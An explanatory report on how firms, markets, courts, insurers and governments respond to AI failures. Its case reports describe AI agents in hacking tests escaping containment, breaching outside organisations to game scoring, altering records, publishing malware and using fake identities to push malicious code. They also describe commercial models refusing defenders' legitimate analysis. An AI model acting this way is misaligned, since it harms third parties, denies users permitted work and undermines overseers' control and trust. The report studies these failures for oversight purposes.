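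Safety commitments can also be too weak even when companies keep them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another but would still fall well short of meeting all the criteria.

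The *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, covers companies' conduct as well as their plans. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than people. The grades depend on the experts' judgment about what companies should do, which another panel might not share.

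AI developers appear to have become less transparent. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores developers on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the indicators and the companies covered changed.

Companies can also withdraw a commitment when keeping it puts them at a disadvantage. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued that it would not help for Anthropic to stop while competitors carried on. This is the race that Friedman describes, and a reason to look for limits that all developers would accept together.

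### Agreed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web describes the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

The plan needs a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

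perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Each p is the probability the model assigned to the word (or part of a word) that actually came next, and N is the number of words. If a model assigned two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, the same as if there had been four equally likely words each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A model can become much better at hacking or research this way without predicting ordinary text any better, so it could stay within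 the limit while becoming more dangerous.

Limits based on many tests would be harder to game, but developers would have to agree on the tests, let someone check the results, and avoid breaking competition law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. A law could set limits without that problem and could also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

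### Gaps in the current rules

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who is covered? | What triggers a duty? | Who checks? | What is the sanction? | Has it been used? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Providers and deployers of listed systems | Sale or use, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Mostly the provider, then national authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Not yet in force |
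| EU rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models on the EU market | Release; extra duties for systemic risk | The Commission's AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Fines possible only since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | A new model or a critical incident | The state; no required audit | Up to $1 million per violation | One public complaint; the state would not comment |
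| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A new model or a critical incident | A new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet in force |
| Federal review before release | Developers that volunteer | The developer's own choice | Security agencies, in secret | None in the order | No sanction to use |
| Export controls on models | A developer the government names | No published criteria | The Commerce Department | Loss of permission to serve foreign nationals | Yes, against Anthropic |
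| White House accord | Six companies | Signing | Internal teams and an outside auditor | None | No sanction to use |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers in three tiers | Model size, revenue and spending | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the government | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Not enacted |

Only one measure here has clearly stopped a company from offering a model, and it had no published criteria. The measures with detailed criteria are new, not yet in force, or still only a bill. Most of the American rules don't cover the bank's lending AI because they deal with catastrophes. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to the bank, but none of the American measures in the table would require anyone to look for a pattern in its loan refusals.

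Even a perfect compliance record would not show that a law had reduced harm. Suppose developers have 100 serious incidents in a year and report 10. After a new law, they have 60 and report 45. Reports have more than quadrupled, although incidents have fallen by 40%. Reports could also fall because companies had become worse at noticing incidents. In Gujarat, a regulator that counted only violations would have missed the fall in pollution.

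Researchers would ideally compare companies that a law covers with similar ones that it does not. This is difficult for frontier developers, because there are few of them and most large ones do business in California, but it is easier for lenders. European authorities could use the delay until December 2027 to collect figures on wrongful loan refusals, then see whether these fall faster at banks whose systems come under the Act than at otherwise similar banks whose older systems are exempt.

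### Whether strict rules favour large companies

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales than a small one. Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, offers some evidence that this advantage matters. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that one week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside companies for services such as advertising and analytics when serving EU visitors. The market for these services had also become 17% more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising.

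The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that their bill covers only a handful of companies, an argument Representative Scott Franklin makes in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The bill's thresholds support this, since a developer needs a yearly audit only after spending at least $1 billion over three years. If each audit cost $1 million, as Brundage and colleagues estimate for a moderate one, three audits would add 0.3% to that spending. The EU's high-risk rules could burden small companies more, because those rules apply to providers of hiring software of any size.

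Voluntary schemes can favour large companies too. Under the June order, developers may give "trusted partners" early access to a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that officials who help choose these partners could give some companies an advantage over others, because those left out would have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. They still think the security benefits justify this risk.

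A second objection is that lawmakers will misjudge the risks. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which became a central issue after ChatGPT appeared the following year. Thresholds based on computing power may also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability with less of it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold to exempt models that proved harmless, but not lower it to cover smaller models that proved dangerous.

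Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that the law should set a goal and let competing licensed verifiers update the tests. This would make it easier to correct a bad test, but as with Ball's scheme, developers might choose the most lenient verifier. Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

Waiting for better knowledge does not guarantee better rules. In May 2026 Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that a government without a settled process would overreact to a serious threat. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic 17 days later.

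## The record of lawsuits, insurers, investors and customers

Governments have so far used few of their new powers over AI. Investors, customers, insurers and injured people could act without new laws, so their actions are a fairer test of self-correction than any model.

### Share prices after AI failures

If investors expect an AI failure to cost a company money, its share price should fall when the news comes out. Researchers measure the fall with an event study, which separates the effect of the news from the movement of the whole market. The "abnormal return" on a given day is

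AR = r − (α + β × r_m)

where r is the return on the company's shares that day and r_m is the return on the market. The numbers α and β describe how the shares normally move with the market. Researchers estimate them from an earlier period, so that the news itself does not distort them. For example, *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of shares that became eligible for certain stock indexes, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event.

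Suppose a newspaper reports that the bank's lending AI discriminates against women. The bank's shares normally move 1.2 times as much as the market (α = 0, β = 1.2).

| Day | Market | Bank's shares | Expected return | Abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.0% | −4.2% | −1.2% | −3.0% |
| 2 | +0.5% | +0.1% | +0.6% | −0.5% |
| 3 | 0.0% | +0.8% | 0.0% | +0.8% |

The abnormal returns add up to −2.7%. If the bank was worth $20 billion, the news cost its shareholders about $540 million.

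Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies this way. The failures reduced the companies' value, and small companies lost more than large ones. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. Investors may therefore react least to fairness failures, the kind of fault the bank's AI has.

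Estimates of the loss are weak. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) puts the average short-term loss at 21.04%, but it covers only five American firms, so one very bad case could account for much of the average. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days. Short windows keep out unrelated news but can't show whether the loss lasts. In research on cyberattacks, average losses that looked highly significant have disappeared after corrections for statistical bias.

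Bad news about one AI company can also move its rivals' share prices, which makes the damage to the company harder to measure. If the rivals' shares rise, and researchers compare the company with an index that includes those rivals, they will overstate the damage. Brattle warns in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) that these spillovers can bias the estimate in either direction.

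Banks also bear some of the cost of AI failures themselves. McLemore and Mihov (2025), in *AI and Operational Losses*, found that large American banks with more AI investment lost more per dollar of assets to fraud by outsiders, problems with clients and system failures. Banks that invest heavily in AI may differ in other ways, so this does not prove that AI caused the losses. The study also counts only the banks' own losses, which leaves out harm to people such as the nurse.

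### Developers without a share price

Until recently, investors could not react in this way to a frontier developer's failures unless the developer belonged to a larger listed company. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first company focused on frontier AI to list its shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). By 4 December, the shares had traded on only 11 days. *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) gives 120 days as an example of the period needed to estimate α and β. For Anthropic, that period would end around May 2027.

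Early signs show that investors can reward a risky ability. Anthropic's shares rose from about $82 to over $110 in the week to 1 December. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) attributes the rise partly to the company's inclusion in a major index and partly to news that its models might have broken some quantum-encryption standards. Such an ability would be valuable to Anthropic but could be dangerous for anyone who relies on those standards.

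Anthropic's public shareholders can sell their shares but can't take control of the company. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This could stop impatient investors from cutting safety spending, but it would equally let managers ignore investors who wanted more safety spending.

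OpenAI is still private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said at its 2026 developer conference that it would not go public until it could make confident claims about safety, because public investors might press it to put their expectations first. Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private* reports that the company was meanwhile raising money privately. Private investors value the company only at occasional funding rounds, so it is hard to connect a change in its value with a particular failure.

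A company that lists its shares must disclose risks. Anthropic's prospectus warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than oversight, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Investors learn much less from such a general warning than they would from a list of incidents.

### What customers can see

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Users posted examples over the weekend, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. The reversal was easy because anyone could see the flattery in an ordinary conversation, the examples embarrassed the company, and OpenAI still had the old version.

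But customers had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI later explained that it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users who tried it before the release had liked it, though some of OpenAI's own testers had felt that something was wrong. Mitchell and colleagues fear a similar feedback loop with agents.

Customers may demand a product that is bad for some of them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the old model, and OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers within days. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes a lawsuit over a Colorado man's suicide that November, which alleges that the design of the version he used fostered "unhealthy dependencies". If that is right, the warmth that some customers wanted back may have harmed others.

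In a 2026 case, ordinary customers could not react to a warning about a user because they could not see it, and the people in danger did not have to be customers. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the user's account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, according to a lawsuit quoted in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI closed the account, but the user opened another. Authorities say that in February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. By September, 37 lawsuits accused OpenAI of failing to warn the police. The newer ones allege that its public relations staff overruled a recommendation to do so, which OpenAI denies.

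### The Tesla Autopilot verdict

Outsiders can still sue, but van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung warn in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that lawsuits can take years or even decades, and that plaintiffs must show how the developer's conduct led to their injury. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida using Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs an attentive driver. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside the SUV.

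In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 Autopilot crash. It ordered the company to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages (Jalopnik, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla says an agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, 2026). That would reduce the total to about $170 million. In November Tesla asked an appeals court to throw out the whole verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

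Blaming the driver had worked for Tesla in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the Florida case was the first with a victim outside the car. This matters for human oversight because it is harder to blame a bystander for not supervising the car.

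Since the verdict, Tesla has settled several other cases before trial. One concerned a February 2023 crash that killed the driver of a Model S when it hit a parked fire engine. Tesla settled that case in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Confidential settlements can compensate families sooner, but they keep other drivers and insurers from hearing evidence that a trial would have made public.

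Tesla made the main safety change before the verdict, in response to a regulator. In December 2023, after a federal investigation, it recalled about two million cars in the United States to strengthen Autopilot's checks on whether drivers were paying attention.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in early 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. Garcia sued the company that October, and other families followed. In autumn 2025 the company barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases on undisclosed terms.

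Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its settlements of the lawsuits against it were still neither final nor paid, according to F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, which cites Reuters. The lawsuits contributed to its trouble, but so did high spending on computing and staff, which left it losing $8 million to $9 million a month. In December it announced that it would sell its app for $24.7 million in cash and a technology licence to Disney for $20 million, subject to a judge's approval (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). The two sums together equal about five months of its losses.

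The company had already lost much of its value. Disney had hired 66 of its 86 employees and was due to pay them $180 million over three years, about four times the cash from both sales, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. Officials from 41 states complained that the hiring had deterred other bidders. The case also shows that a company can become unable to pay court judgments even without a catastrophe. The families may still be able to recover money from Google, which the bankruptcy does not automatically protect.

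OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility in court and blamed "misuse" of ChatGPT. In May 2026, the company added a feature that can alert another person when a user expresses suicidal intentions. Some of these features need the user's consent in advance and are available only to adults, according to Babel's *Матір загиблої дівчини подала до суду на OpenAI*.

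The changes have not ended the lawsuits. Mathias Habib, who was 15, died in April 2026, and his parents allege that ChatGPT did not alert them during the 23 days after he asked it about ending his life (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix counted eight new complaints against OpenAI from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Several families' cases were before a San Francisco court around the start of December, so it is too early to say whether courts will hold OpenAI responsible.

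### A hidden pattern in court

The case most like the bank's involved SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants. In 2021 a property manager rejected Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, because of her low score, and said it could not override the result. Louis and others sued, alleging that the scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic applicants with vouchers. SafeRent denied wrongdoing but settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 and agreed to stop scoring voucher holders for five years unless independent experts validated a new score.

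Louis could sue because the manager said a screening service had made the decision. The bank might tell the nurse only that the application had failed.

### Insurance as private regulation

An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists ways it can do this. If the bank bought cover against claims of unfair lending, the insurer could:

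- charge a lower premium if tests found no bias
- make the bank pay the first part of every claim
- inspect the system and monitor how officers use it
- refuse to cover large loans that no officer had reviewed
- refuse to pay if the bank had broken the policy's conditions.

Insurance also creates moral hazard, because the bank has less reason to be careful when someone else pays. The effect on safety depends on which influence is stronger. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has an interest in the answer, but Trout lists failures as well as successes. Some insurers have charged too little in order to win customers, and some have encouraged companies to hide information.

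Insurance alone may make people less careful, but it can make them more careful if the insurer monitors them well. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that traffic deaths rose when American states made more drivers buy car insurance. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman later found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount drove about 30% more safely while they were being monitored.

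Cyber insurance has mostly lacked good monitoring. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that in more than two decades cyber insurance did little to reduce companies' exposure to attacks. Companies did not have to report most incidents, so insurers could not tell how common they were. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers judged a company's security mainly by questionnaires, and often set its premium by its revenue or industry.

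This removes much of the incentive to improve. Suppose the bank could spend $400,000 a year on bias testing that would cut its expected claims from $2 million to $1.2 million. If the insurer could verify the improvement and lowered the premium by the same $800,000, the bank would gain $400,000. If the premium depended only on revenue, the bank would still pay for the tests, but the insurer would keep the $800,000.

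Cyber insurers also struggled to learn from their own claims. The lawyers they sent to manage an incident sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, because a plaintiff could use it in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same problems with many kinds of AI, though not with self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

### What insurers have done about AI

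In late 2025 several American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026. An exclusion can make a company more careful, because it has to pay for accidents itself, but it can also leave victims without compensation if the company can't pay.

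Others have begun to sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced a policy that covers losses when an AI tool, assessed beforehand, performs worse than expected. Trout's employer audits AI agents against its own standard as a basis for insuring them. These audits are a form of private inspection, but the policies are too new to show whether they reduce accidents. An insurer that wants to sell more policies also has a reason not to make the audit too demanding.

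Trout thinks a single specialised insurer would be best for covering catastrophes, ideally one owned by the few large developers it insured. Each developer would then have a reason to care about the others' safety, much as under Friedman's proposal. But Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless the government requires developers to buy catastrophe insurance.

### Which harms markets have corrected

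The cases differ greatly in how long a correction took.

| Speed | Harm | First important change | Delay | What came before it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | GPT-4o flattered its users | OpenAI restored the old version | 3 days after the release | Public complaints |
| Slower | ChatGPT allegedly contributed to Adam Raine's suicide | Parental controls | 5 months after the death | A lawsuit |
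| Slow | Character.AI allegedly contributed to a teenager's suicide | No open-ended chats for minors | About 20 months after the death | Lawsuits and pressure from lawmakers |
| Slow | SafeRent's scores allegedly discriminated | No scores for most voucher holders | About 3 years after Louis's refusal | A lawsuit |
| Slow | Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention | Recall of two million cars | 4 years and 8 months after the Florida crash | A federal investigation |
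| Not in time | OpenAI did not tell police about a flagged account | None that prevented the shooting | – | Lawsuits came afterwards |

Only one of the five completed changes happened without a lawsuit or a regulator's involvement. The real share of changes made this way is probably higher, because companies fix many small faults after complaints that never make the news. The order of events does not prove that the lawsuits caused the changes, since Character.AI and OpenAI also faced bad publicity at the time. Still, the only fault corrected quickly was one that users could see and that was easy to undo.

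Disclosure rules can help markets with the slower cases. Most early cyber policies covered only breaches of personal data, because state laws already required companies to report those and insurers had figures on them. California's SB 53 may eventually produce similar figures on the most serious incidents at frontier developers. An insurer covering the bank's lending AI would still have to rely largely on what the bank chose to tell it.

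## Case reports: who noticed the failure and what corrected it

Customers, insurers and courts can respond to a failure only after somebody notices it. Case reports can show who noticed, how long it took, and whether they had the power to act. The cases below involve frontier developers' own tests, welfare agencies, a test car and a war.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped the environment and attacked Hugging Face to try to cheat on the test. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

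OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published in August, gives the following sequence.

| Date | What happened | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
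| 5 July | After an internal service failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
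| 19 July | Another alert revealed suspicious activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began to investigate and stopped the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them | The companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident |

OpenAI therefore connected its agents with the attack 12 days after they reached the internet and 55 days after one of its teams first saw the warning signs. There were alerts before the breach, but different people saw different parts of the problem, and those who investigated the June alert let the test continue. That decision may look worse in hindsight than it did at the time. Judging it fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

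Hugging Face found the intrusion with AI tools that sort through security signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. However, the tools recognised an attack but did not call the staff on duty, according to the security company Anzenna. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

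Safeguards on other companies' AI also hindered the analysis of the attack. Hugging Face tried using commercial models, but they refused much of the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to an openly available Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

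### Where the accounts differ

When OpenAI (2026) first took responsibility on 21 July, it said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". The August report shows that the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI connected the alert with the attack on Hugging Face only after the two companies compared findings, and by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion.

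The accounts also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. If that is right, keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would not have removed the reason for the attack.

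Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluation group METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the investigation. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. But their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the company's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated, or whether its planned changes were adequate. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions.

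The outside investigators had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that the model had misled them. Agents had also altered small parts of about 7% of the records. An outside investigation can therefore have wide access and still depend on the developer to choose the questions and on AI to read the evidence.

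### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start checking its own hacking tests on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all such tests the same day, and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in an environment built by its testing partner, Irregular, had left access open, and neither company had noticed.

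Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. In one incident, a model published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 systems installed it. The registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour.

Anthropic had records of its models' actions but generally reviewed only a sample of them. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs it examined. An auditor who read a random 1% of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99⁶). Sampling can work well for a fault that affects many loan applicants, but it is a poor way to find a rare, serious event.

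In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set of tests that the full search had missed. It found a fourth incident in them, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents in its September assessment. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment, largely because the models kept saying they thought the targets were simulated. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. The September account also says that one model deleted records held by a victim, which the July account had not mentioned. Both changes are reasons to be cautious about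 any report written within days of an incident.

### A malicious change that a person refused

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar failure later that month. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them what they must not do with it.

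In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused it. This case met all the conditions for effective oversight: the change could not take effect without approval, and the maintainer understood the code, had reason to protect the project, and did not have to decide quickly. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code also opened it in an isolated environment as a precaution.

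AISI's own staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, about three days after it began, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. They began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour. Later that day they cut off all access to the models and briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

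The case supports having a person approve important changes, but not relying on that person alone. AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, stopped them. It now plans to monitor tests as they run and to require a reason for giving agents internet access.

### Incidents that came out later

On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a test. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a configuration mistake by the testing company Irregular, which had also built the environments involved in Anthropic's incidents. When several developers use the same testing company, a weakness at that company can affect all of them.

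Google knew in July that its Gemini model had entered real companies' systems in three cases. It said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them in September, according to Willison (2026). Google said it had not disclosed the cases because the model caused no harm and stopped each time it identified the target as real. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* notes that OpenAI also kept quiet about agents that had taken over a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it.

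A developer may reasonably choose not to announce a harmless incident, but if each developer decides alone, outsiders can't tell whether such incidents are becoming more common. Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI had published, so when one company doesn't publish, others may also take longer to find their own.

### What the companies and governments changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and delayed its next release, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports evidence that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using forbidden methods, so better containment would fix only part of the problem.

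OpenAI's most relevant change is that it now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Its monitors can also now call staff at any hour. On 27 June the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. Under the new rule, it would have stopped unless somebody could show that the alert was false.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but a known incident is easier to detect than a new one, and staff would still have had to act on the alert. Anthropic ran a similar check and found that one type of monitor would have missed its most worrying incident, because the monitor accepted the model's statement that nothing was real.

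Anthropic paused its hacking tests and added a monitor that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company now asks outside testers to confirm that an environment is sealed, state what is off limits, and watch the tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also admits that human reviewers had dismissed valid warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. It says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

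Governments mostly responded by seeking information. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta about its containment and how it authorised weaker safeguards during tests. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents. On 23 July, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a large developer to slow or shut down a model. But the bill's duty to report incidents excludes those that happen during "structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would therefore not have required a report of any of the summer's test breaches.

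In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Most of these changes are still voluntary.

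### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used simple automation, not AI. It compared the income people had reported while claiming benefits with their yearly income in tax records. When the two did not match, it often divided the yearly figure evenly across 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half. The yearly income is A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight on average. The system would attribute A$500 of undeclared income to each fortnight on benefits, although the student earned nothing in those fortnights.

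Officials had previously checked such mismatches with employers. The new scheme made the people accused of owing money disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in its July 2023 report that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not comply with the law. The government went ahead without changing the law.

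People who received the demands complained publicly from late 2016. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that a debt based only on averaging was invalid. The department did not appeal, so the argument never reached a higher tribunal, whose decision would have been public. The national ombudsman investigated the scheme that year but did not settle whether it was legal. The commission found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office.

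The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared a debt unlawful in a case brought by Deanna Amato. In a later class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Overseers could see what was wrong with the scheme, but the government took about five years from the first legal warning to correct it.

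### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded that they repay years of childcare benefits over small mistakes. AI was only partly involved. A self-learning model scored applications for risk, using whether the applicant was Dutch as one input, and an official then checked those with high scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that these officials got no explanation of why the model had flagged an application, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

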